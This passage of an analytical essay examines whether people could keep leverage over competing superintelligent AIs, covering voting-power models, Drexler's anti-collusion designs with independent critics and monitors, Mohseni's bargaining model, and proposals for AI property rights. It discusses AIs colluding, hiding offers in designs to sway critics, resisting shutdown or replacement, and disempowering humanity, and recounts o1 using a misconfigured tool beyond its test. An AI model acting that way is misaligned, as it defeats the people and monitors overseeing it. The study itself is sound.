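A made-up example, not taken from any of these writers, shows how this could work. Two AIs have 49 votes each, people have 2, and winning takes 51. No one can win alone, but any two of the three can win together, so people's 2 votes count for as much as either AI's 49.

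The Shapley-Shubik index is a standard measure of this kind of power. A party's index is the fraction of all the possible orders of joining a coalition in which that party's votes bring the total up to the winning number. Three parties can join in six orders. When the split is 49, 49 and 2, the second party to join always brings the total to at least the 51 needed to win. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

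| Votes (stronger AI, weaker AI, people) | Stronger AI's index | Weaker AI's index | People's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50, 48, 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 60, 38, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People's power halves when a single vote moves from one AI to the other, and it disappears when the stronger AI reaches 51 votes. If people had 10 votes instead of 2, they would keep some power even with a wider gap between the AIs. In general, people have power only if that gap is no larger than what they can contribute.

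When the AIs are evenly matched, people can also attract an ally by asking for a smaller share than the other AI would. Suppose the winners divide 100 units between them, and the two AIs plan to take 50 each. People could offer one of them 90 and keep only 10. The other AI could beat that offer only by accepting less than 10. This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky, since an AI that cares only about its own goals should prefer the ally that asks for the least.

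Somebody can always make a better offer, whatever the parties have agreed, so the result depends on who can make a binding deal. Even with 49 votes each, the two AIs have 98 together, and if they can bind themselves to an equal split, they can ignore anything people offer. The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, but Yudkowsky expects the AIs to join with each other first.

People could also lose their leverage if the AI they backed won. Once it had defeated its rival, it might no longer need their votes, and they would have only its promise to rely on. A partly aligned AI might keep that promise willingly, so it would be the obvious ally if people could identify it.

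### Designing AIs so that collusion fails

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that superintelligent AIs need not collude. He objects to the picture of a few powerful minds pursuing their own goals and bargaining over the future. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he returns to the argument and describes how people could organise AI more like a company. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report back.

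Drexler thinks collusion is easier among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know what situation they are in. It is easier still if it can survive a few defections. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and often have reasons to do so besides preventing collusion. For instance, using several different critics improves the quality of answers, and fixed models that start every task afresh give more consistent results.

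In the staples and paperclips example, several AIs would propose designs, and each design would go to ten critics with different training. A critic would see one design, remember nothing of earlier ones, and not know who else was checking. If each critic had an independent 80 per cent chance of going along with the designer, all ten would do so only about 11 per cent of the time. Shared flaws would invalidate this calculation, as they would the calculation of the chance that at least one AI is aligned, and Drexler accepts that copies of one model may have to count as a single source. People would also have to tell real alarms from false ones, because otherwise a single overcautious critic could block every design.

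These restrictions don't block all communication, because the critics have to read the design. In Yudkowsky's second version, the designer hides its offer there. For the offer to work, a critic must understand it and want something that a share of the universe could provide. A system that only assesses the design and has no further aims would have no use for a share.

### What developers would have to build

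Whether AIs will have further aims depends on training, which is Christiano's main reason for doubting that collusion is inevitable. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to an AI that would have improved its results on the current example. In mathematically simple (convex) settings, this guarantees that over many rounds the AI's total error is at most that of any fixed alternative that faces the same inputs, plus a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

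An agent that lets a cookie thief go in the hope of a later favour does badly by this standard. It is compared with an agent that stops every thief but gets the same sequence of opportunities, including any that the first agent's leniency created. The second agent earns more, so this kind of training should push agents towards stopping thieves.

Modern neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. Christiano also concedes that training might produce an agent with aims of its own because such an agent turned out to be the easiest way to do many tasks. He broadly agrees that designers who combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect only some mixture of those goals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

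Yudkowsky must therefore assume that developers will build, deliberately or not, AIs that care about what happens after their task is done. Those AIs must also know enough about the world to recognise other AIs they could cooperate with, and be able to verify or predict what those AIs will do. Drexler must assume that developers can get superintelligent work from systems without these features, and can control what each system knows. The hope that people could tip the balance between competing AIs applies to AIs with power and goals of their own, which Drexler would rather nobody built.

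Drexler's reply also has to cover developers who ignore his advice. When he posted the argument online in 2022, he stressed that he was claiming only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that failed would not refute him. Yudkowsky answered that fairly weak AIs might well fail to cooperate, but asked how they would stop the stronger ones that somebody else would build six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems first to plan and build defences that would leave later AIs little room to do harm.

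McCluskey expects the truth to be somewhere between Yudkowsky's view and the Foresight Institute's hopes for checks and balances, and finds it fairly scary that he can't tell which is closer. He thinks AIs will cooperate better with each other than with people, for example by exchanging complex concepts directly instead of putting them into words. But he doubts that AIs of roughly human ability will be able to merge their goals, even if current AIs sometimes collude in experiments. Developers may have little reason to select AIs for understanding one another, as evolution heavily selected people to do. In the meantime, people might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever goals the AIs eventually share.

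He compares people's position to that of cats, which are very good at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision. The Amish are a more hopeful case. They negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue, since an Amish person who starts a lawsuit can expect to be expelled from the community. A weaker group can gain something from a stronger one by making its promises reliable, though the Amish, who have thrived in North America, failed to preserve their culture in Europe.

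McCluskey estimates a 50 per cent chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice. He thinks a developer with a security expert's outlook would happily accept the drawbacks of preventing collusion, but he expects that a typical software developer would not unless concern about collusion became widespread.

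## The view that choice loses its value once AIs no longer need people

On the third view, sufficiently capable AIs will have no use for people's cooperation, so people will gain nothing by choosing between them. Even if developers prevent collusion and the AIs remain rivals, the AIs would compete for people's cooperation only if it were useful to them.

Mohseni, who has developed this view in the most detail, argues that exchange protects people only while they have leverage, and that once they lose it, they will be better off than they were before AI only if the AIs care about them. Mohseni is responding to the hope that people and AIs will remain in a mutualism, the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for instance, argues that people will keep their bargaining power if AI complements their work, because they will remain indispensable.

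### The model

In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are when people control them. This payoff rises steeply while people have little and flattens as they get more.

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so people can reach the same payoff with less. If *s* rises to 10, they need only a tenth of the resources.

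The AI has a goal of its own, and its output is the amount of that goal it achieves. It produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ (kappa) is its capability, as long as people get enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Call this amount the upkeep share. If people get less than that, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what its resources could otherwise produce. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its output and people's payoff, with its alignment α (alpha) as the weight on people:

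(1 − α) × output + α × people's payoff.

The examples below use these values, which are only for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Productivity of resources in people's hands (1 before AI) | 10 |
| κ | Capability: the AI's output per unit of resources | 100 |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its output the AI could produce without people | varies |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to people's payoff | 0 at first |
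| δ (delta) | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| γ (gamma) | Fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails | 0 unless stated |
| | Upkeep share | 0.04 |

### The most an AI would give up

An AI that does not care about people will make a deal with them only if it produces more that way. If it gives people a share *x* of the resources in a deal, it produces κ(1 − *x*). Without a deal, it keeps all the resources but works less well, and produces κθ. It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ.

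Capability doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies both sides. An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much both from cooperating and from working alone. People's position weakens as the AI becomes more independent. They need 0.1 in the example, so exchange can keep them at or above their baseline only until θ reaches 0.9. If resources became twenty times as productive as before AI, they would need only 0.05 and exchange could work until θ reached 0.95, but it can't work at θ = 1, however little they need.

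People can raise the limit if they can harm the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output in a breakdown, it would produce only κ(θ − γ) alone, and the most it would give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. Suppose the AI is fully independent, but people could destroy 15 of the 100 units it produces. It would give up as much as 0.15 of its output to prevent that, which is more than people need. But if its capability then grew tenfold and people could still destroy only 15 units, γ would fall to 0.015, and the AI would no longer give up as much as they need.

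Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks in this way, but whether it does depends on the kind of damage people can do. Wrecking a particular data centre destroys a fixed amount of the AI's wealth, which matters less as the AI gets richer, but shutting down every system at once would remove the same fraction of its output however rich it was. Even if the threat of a shutdown kept people safe, Mohseni would not call the result mutualism, because the AI would be better off without them.

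### What competition changes

The limit so far applies to a single AI. Now suppose two AIs bid to work with people, who can work with only one, and neither AI cares about people. The winner produces κ(1 − *x*) and the loser κθ.

At θ = 0.5, the loser produces 50. If one AI offers people a share of 0.3, it keeps 70. Its rival then offers 0.31, because keeping 69 is better than losing and having 50. The bidding continues until the offer reaches 0.5, when the winner also keeps 50 and neither AI gains by winning. People end up with the entire value of their cooperation, five times what they need to match their baseline.

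At θ = 0.95, the loser produces 95, and no AI will bid more than 0.05. People's payoff is then 0.39, almost 40 per cent below what they had before AI. At θ = 1, the loser produces as much as the winner, and no AI bids at all.

In general, the bidding stops at 1 − θ, and adding more AIs would not raise it. Competition sets the price of what people supply, but it does not create demand for it. Ten rival car makers, for example, would not bid for a saddler's services. Mohseni adds that copies of one AI, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, in which case people would get even less.

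This result is consistent with Collina and colleagues' theorem, because the AIs in their model still need the user to make a decision that suits the AIs' goals, while fully independent AIs do not.

The bidding model assumes that the loser can go on producing κθ undisturbed, so it may understate the price people could get. If the winner could use people's help to defeat its rival, the loser might end up with nothing, and both would bid much more to avoid that. Such AIs arguably still depend on people, even if they have their own robots and power stations. But as with the two AIs that had 49 votes each, this demand lasts only while the rivals are closely matched.

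### Why a strong AI may pay less than the baseline

Even an AI that badly needs people may leave them worse off than they were before AI. It would give up at most 1 − θ, and the actual amount depends on its bargaining weight.

An AI with all the bargaining weight will offer the smallest share that people accept and that keeps them working. If talks failed, people would lose half of their baseline payoff of 0.63, leaving them about 0.32. The upkeep share of 0.04 gives them 0.33, so they accept it. This is true even at θ = 0.5, when the AI would lose half its output without them.

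Rival bidders would solve this problem, because an AI that paid only for upkeep would lose people to one that paid more.

| Independence (θ) | Share people need | Share from one AI with all the bargaining weight | Share from rival AIs that bid for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On this view, competition between AIs is most valuable to people while the AIs still depend heavily on them, and it loses its value just when people most need protection.

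Mohseni also traces an imagined transition in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining weight rise together, along with the cost of conflict for people. Resources become only three times as productive, so people need a third of them to stay at their baseline. The AI will accept leaving them that share until its independence reaches two thirds. But people fall below their baseline much earlier, when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, because its bargaining weight has by then risen to about 0.6. At that point the AI still relies on people for almost two thirds of its output.

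### Would AIs become that independent?

Mohseni assumes that AIs become more independent of people as they become more capable, but doesn't try to prove it. Full independence would require AIs that can do all the work people do, including the physical work of making chips and running power stations.

The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power. In his model, wages end up equal to the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions his assumption that all tasks take the same amount of computing power to automate. Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, often take a huge amount of computation, while mathematics and logic take relatively little.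 If automating essential physical tasks took enough computing power, people could go on doing them for a very long time, or indefinitely if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it were enough.

That would keep labour's share of income above zero, but this may not be enough for people. In the example, AIs that depend on people for 5 per cent of their output still won't pay them what they need. The people who do the essential jobs would also have to avoid undercutting one another, or their pay would fall further.

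### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ is 1, people have nothing to offer in exchange, and an AI will leave them a decent share only if it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care.

To bring people up to their baseline, the AI has to give up a share of 0.1. At κ = 100, this costs it 10 units of output, to which it gives the weight 1 − α. People get a payoff of 0.63, to which it gives the weight α. It does better by sharing than by keeping everything only if

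0.63α > 10(1 − α),

which requires α to be greater than 10/10.63, or about 0.94. This holds whatever the two sides' bargaining weights and whatever rule they use to divide the gains, because a less aligned AI would be worse off for having people around.

An AI with all the bargaining weight has to care slightly more, because it can stop giving whenever it likes. It will stop when keeping the next small amount of resources would serve its own goal more than giving it away would serve its concern for people. People benefit less from each additional unit, gaining an average of 6.3 per unit over the first tenth of resources but only 3.7 per unit by the end of it. The AI will give the full tenth only if 3.7α is at least 100(1 − α), so α must be at least 100/103.7, or about 0.96.

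These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so they don't mean that 96 per cent of the AI's motives must be good. If people's payoff ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, an AI that behaved in exactly the same way would have an alignment of about 0.21. Mohseni therefore draws conclusions only from how the required alignment changes. With the units fixed, it rises to 0.996 if capability grows from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes.

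An AI could also fall short because training taught it to care about something easy to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are, which only partly tracks how well off they are. If the measure moves only half as much as people's real payoff, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.97 behaves like one with 0.94, which is below the requirement.

### Would an AI always want more?

The requirement approaches perfect alignment only if AIs have what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at their baseline. This condition fails if AIs can have enough, or if resources become more productive in people's hands as fast as AIs become more capable. For example, if *s* rose from 10 to 100 while κ rose from 100 to 1,000, the requirement would stay at 0.96.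 Mohseni doubts that technology can keep reducing what people need in this way, since they will always need some land, food and energy.

How much depends on this premise is clear from the simulations. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values, first with AIs whose output becomes more valuable to them as capability rises and then with AIs for which it doesn't. In the first set, about 42 per cent of cases required an alignment of 0.9 or more. In the other set, none did. When independence, people's cost of conflict and the AI's bargaining weight were all high, the median requirement was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. (The percentages reflect the range of values Mohseni tried, so they are not probabilities.)

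Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024) gives several reasons to expect AIs that always want more. The simplest is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. An AI that wants little might still build a more ambitious successor to do its work. And if training gives an AI a hundred desires, only one has to be open-ended for the AI to want all the energy it can get.

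He also points to an incident during OpenAI's testing of its model o1. The testers asked o1 to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model looked around the network, found a misconfigured management tool, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistent AIs. It is weaker evidence of insatiable goals, because o1 was still doing the task it had been given, and an AI can pursue a task relentlessly and still stop when the task is done.

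The commercial argument is the most troubling for anyone who hopes choice will protect people. Customers who want cures for diseases will prefer the AIs that try hardest, so their choices may favour the same trait that makes an independent AI dangerous.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky argues that the AI still wouldn't leave one unless it wanted to. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

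Others think even a slight wish to spare people might be enough for an AI to keep them alive. Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thinks keeping the planet habitable would delay its growth by something like a month rather than a year. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise concludes that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive, but that its industrial expansion would drive them extinct if the AI had no motive to spare them. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, adds that training might also give an AI a motive to kill people or alter them without their consent, although it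 considers this unlikely to be a large factor.

Mohseni asks for almost perfect alignment, even though sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources, because an AI may not measure the loss as a fraction of what it has. Suppose two AIs each control all of the Sun's light, and people need Earth's sunlight to match their baseline of 0.63.

- One AI values the whole of the Sun's light at 100. Leaving Earth its sunlight costs it less than a ten-millionth of a unit, and an alignment of about one ten-millionth would be enough.
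- The other values Earth's sunlight at 100, and every further equal amount at another 100. It is fantastically rich by its own standards, yet leaving Earth its sunlight still costs it 100, and it needs an alignment above 0.99.

A faint concern for people will save them from an AI whose desire for resources has a limit, but not from one that values every additional unit as much as the first, even though sparing people would require the same physical sacrifice from both. Nobody yet knows which kind of AI training would produce, or whether that AI would have even a faint concern for people. Yudkowsky's point about a hundred desires also works in people's favour, since one of those desires might be for people to survive.

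Survival is a much lower standard than the pre-AI baseline. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so MIRI calculates that keeping everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People could be kept alive on that much power and still lose almost everything else they valued.

People might value the ability to correct the AI. Mohseni analyses an AI with a satiable goal and all the bargaining weight, and people for whom no increase in consumption would make up for losing all control. The better oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept it. If people give control and consumption equal weight and the AI's goal is almost fully satisfied, the required alignment is about 0.17 when there is a 10 per cent chance that they would use their control to correct the AI, and about 0.67 when they are certain to. This requirement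 doesn't keep growing with capability, but even an AI that is easily satisfied might refuse people something important to them.

### Could an AI leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need people might also have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, compares people's future position to that of hunter-gatherers today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, someone who hated their policies would have a motive to fight them. Because they don't, almost nobody has that motive. Barnett argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to eliminate, but eliminating them also achieves less.

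The argument is convincing about deliberate attacks but less so about competition for resources. Hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world and lost nearly all of it to farmers and states that wanted the land. Barnett considers a similar problem, that people kill large numbers of wild animals just by clearing forests, but doubts that AIs would treat people the same way.

A commenter on the post describes how the terms might worsen even if both sides always preferred a deal to a war. The AIs could threaten to take what people own, and people would pay them not to. Over time, the AIs would lose less by fighting and people would have less to offer, so each new deal would be worse for people than the last. Eventually the AIs might offer only a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than fighting. Barnett replies that AIs would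 add so much to the economy that people could expect a comfortable retirement even if they had to give in to some extortion.

Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. In the model, δ is then 0 and people keep their baseline without a deal. The mutualism would end, but people would be no worse off than before AI. They are worse off only if the AI also wants something they have, such as land or energy. An AI with insatiable goals would want those things, so the hope that AIs will leave people alone and the hope that they will spare people at little sacrifice to themselves both depend on AIs having goals that can be satisfied.

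### Horses and mitochondria

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reassuring comparison with nature. It argues that when creatures with conflicting goals live side by side, they overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. This may be true, but a peaceful arrangement can still be bad for the weaker side, and biology also has examples of what happens when the stronger side's needs change.

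Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have lasted inside their hosts for well over a billion years, in perhaps the most successful partnership between unequals. But most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, so the host controls them. They last because the host needs them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do its mitochondrion's essential work, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether.

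Horses are the more familiar example. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Yudkowsky notes that it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on, even if it is still useful. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that there are still plenty of horses because some people enjoy having them around. Those horses live on terms that their owners choose. Mohseni thinks a similar arrangement between people and AIs would make people the domesticated species, which is what those who hope for mutualism want to avoid.

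The comparison with horses replaced by tractors understates people's bargaining power in one respect. Unlike horses, people own almost everything that AIs would want, and they can see the change coming, so they can negotiate for an income before it arrives.

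## The view that trade, property and law can protect people who are not needed

On the fourth view, people could keep living well from what they own and what they can still sell, even after AIs surpass them at everything. This could happen even if the AIs did not care about people, as long as they found trade more profitable than theft or feared the consequences of stealing.

### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

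In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AIs may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that each party should do the work for which it gives up least, even if someone else could do that work better.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 1,000 units of research or 10 meals, and a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 2 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 units of research for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a unit. Both gain from trading at any rate between those two. At 20 units of research per meal, the person cooks for an hour and receives 40 units of research, when she could have produced only 1 herself. The AI gives her 40 units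 for the two meals, when cooking them itself would have meant giving up 200.

This works only if AI time is limited, since an AI with unlimited time would do both the research and the cooking. Smith thinks computing power will always limit it, because AIs need computing power and people don't. Readers often told him that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he replies that more AI also makes society richer, which creates more valuable work for AIs, so an AI that cooks will always be giving up something more valuable.

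That may keep people in work, but it doesn't ensure good wages. As in Restrepo's model, the cost of replacing the cook limits her wage, and the AI can do an hour of her cooking in 12 minutes. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, but not to zero, once machines take over the last task that only people could do.

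### Who owns the kitchen

The cook also needs food, heating, and somewhere to live and work. If the resources that sustain her for an hour could instead run the AI for half an hour, they would yield either 5 meals or 500 units of research, instead of her 2 meals.

If somebody else owns those resources, she has to outbid the AI for them. She can't, because even at 100 units of research per meal, the most the AI would ever pay, she earns only 200. If she owns them, she can go on cooking without having to bid, or charge the AI rent for whatever she can spare. The AI is equally superior in both cases, and comparative advantage applies in both. She does well in the second only because she owns the kitchen and the AI has to respect her ownership.

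Yudkowsky made this objection in 2024, in the MIRI essay that compares sparing Earth's sunlight to asking a billionaire for $77. He accepts the theorem of comparative advantage but argues that it assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. When Europeans reached the Americas, both sides could have gained from trade, but the Europeans might have gained more by taking the land, because it could be worth more to them than anything its owners' labour produced. Even if AIs want what people sell, they may be able to get it more cheaply elsewhere. The billionaire might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less.

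Smith concedes much of this. He writes that horses disappeared because they competed with other uses for city land and for their keepers' time. AIs and people will both need energy. If AI companies could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He notes that farm businesses already take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

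He still has two reasons for optimism. The cost of building a chip factory roughly doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so computing power may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. He also doubts that governments would let their people starve. In the repost he goes further and calls for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI can never take too much of the land and energy people need. In the example, such a limit would help even a cook who owned nothing, because an AI that had used up its allowance couldn't bid for the land and energy she needs.

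Smith assumes that people own the AIs and that governments can make laws that bind the AIs. He lists the worry that AIs might come to own themselves separately. Yudkowsky writes about AIs that no government can restrain. Comparative advantage explains why an AI would trade with people whose property it has to respect, but it gives the AI no reason to respect that property.

### Living on what people own

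Robin Hanson thinks AIs would have such a reason. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks what someone forced to emigrate would look for in a new country. His answer is a prosperous place where they wouldn't have to fear theft or violence. Few people would choose a country by reading surveys of its inhabitants' values, and nobody would insist that the inhabitants be stupid and sickly.

Hanson thinks people should judge future AIs in the same way. As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, the two will be business partners, so people should want AIs to be capable and law-abiding. Later, when people have little to offer as workers, they will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, and will mainly need their property to be safe. He expects the world to be so rich by then that even a modest "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life.

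On this view, AIs would respect people's property because they need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws cover people, an AI that robs people undermines the rules that protect its own property.

Several readers objected that AIs might simply exterminate people. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He writes that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but organising it would be difficult, blond people might be next, and some short people's best friends are tall. Everyone else could likewise take retired people's savings, but they don't. The victims of such a plan would probably hear about it early, and could retaliate or propose a different victim.

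A simple calculation shows how strongly the fear of being next could deter AIs from taking people's property. Suppose people own 10 per cent of everything and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took people's share and divided it in proportion to what each already had, each AI's holdings would grow by a ninth. An AI that wanted to own as much as possible on average would refuse to join in if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of losing everything in a later seizure. If people owned only 1 per cent, a chance of just over 1 per cent would deter it. People might therefore be safer if they owned less, particularly since Hanson notes that the victims must own enough to make organising a seizure worthwhile.

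The comparison with retired people is too optimistic in one way. Workers protect pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human. But if each generation of AIs is much more capable than the last, this year's AIs may well expect to become obsolete soon, and they would benefit from a rule that owners keep their property after falling behind.

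Trade, property and law can protect people this way only in a multipolar world. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human ownership of capital would matter only if many independent agents, most of them AIs by then, kept trading peacefully under governments, law and property rights. A singleton could rearrange ownership however it liked, so buying shares in an AI company, for instance, would not protect people from it.

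Millidge somewhat doubts that one AI will improve itself fast enough to leave all the others behind, partly because training a successor now takes months. But he worries that competition among many AIs would favour those that devote nothing to people, because an AI that put all its resources into expansion would outgrow one that used some of them to be kind. Hanson's proposal is less vulnerable to this problem, because AIs would only have to leave people's property alone. Competition would still undermine it if AIs gained by stealing from people, which depends on whether other AIs would punish the thief.

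A retirement income also protects people only in proportion to what they own, and many own almost nothing. They would depend on the generosity of wealthier people, or on a government that could still collect taxes.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, propose giving property rights to AIs. Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI that can reason strategically will foresee this and have a reason to resist, and any sign of resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

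They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. People attack by shutting down or reprogramming the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. The game's payoff numbers are only illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

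Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. It earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. So both attack and earn 1,000 each, although they would have earned 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein argue against two legal remedies. Threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour would achieve little, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing left to lose. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't work either, because people can't credibly promise to honour it as AIs become more capable. The right also benefits AIs only by making people worse off, so it may not change which strategy is best.

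They propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrongfully harm them. Corporations already have these rights, even though they are not human and their goals often differ from the public's. Trade would leave both sides better off. People might, for example, give an AI computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, which would make peace worth more to both sides. Fines and other penalties could also start to deter an AI that had property to lose.

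The payoffs in the table show how much trade would have to be worth to make peace possible. Suppose that, over the years, peaceful trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets, and that an attack by either side ends it. Peace is then worth 6,000 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked should still attack, because 1,000 is better than 0. Each side should therefore keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The more trade is worth, the less the two sides have to trust each other. If trade added 10,000, each side should keep the peace as long as it thought the chance of the other doing so was greater than one in nine.

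For trade to keep the peace, its gains must be large for the AI as well as for people. If trade added only 1,000 to what the AI gets, peace would be worth 4,000 to it and a surprise attack 5,000, so it would attack. In Mohseni's model, people have less to offer as AIs become more independent. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task, because AIs would have more valuable work to do. But an AI that won a war would also gain the resources that had sustained people, as in the example of the cook. The more productively it could use those resources, the larger its gains from trade would have to be to prevent an attack.

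Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most capable AIs, those that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AIs might need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking them, so neither trade nor the threat of punishment would restrain them. The proposal is for AIs within a wide range around human ability. Salib and Goldstein expect most AIs to fall within this range in the short and medium term, and they think some superintelligent AIs may still have reasons to trade.

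One objection is that AIs could use their earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that where these rights would make any difference, they would on balance make conflict less likely. That is convincing for an AI that expects to keep needing trade, but less so for one that plans to save its earnings until it no longer needs people.

### When AIs have no reason to attack

Barnett (2024) introduces an early version of Salib and Goldstein's paper in the post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and writes that it matches many of his own thoughts about governing AI. But his argument that people become less worth eliminating as they lose influence also applies to the powerful AIs that Salib and Goldstein leave out. In their game, the AI attacks partly because people might otherwise shut it down, and an AI that people could no longer threaten would not have that motive.

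In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species in much the same position. It lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak ever to resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they treated it. Hume thought humans should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures could not truly own anything, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". In Hume's view, rules of property exist because they are useful to the parties who keep them, and humans would gain nothing by keeping them with these creatures.

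Barnett and Hume could both be right. AIs might leave people undisturbed for a long time, but if they found a use for people's farmland a century from now, then by Hume's reasoning people would have no claim to it. The lack of a claim is a serious problem for Hanson, because a retirement income consists entirely of claims that others have to honour.

Hume's example treats the strong as a single group, but he recognised that they may not stay united. In many nations, he wrote, men denied women all property and together were strong enough to keep doing so, yet women could commonly "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. He was too optimistic about his own country, where husbands generally controlled their wives' property for more than a century afterwards. Still, the weak may win rights if the strong are divided, and Hanson is counting on AIs being divided.

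### Who would enforce the law against the strong

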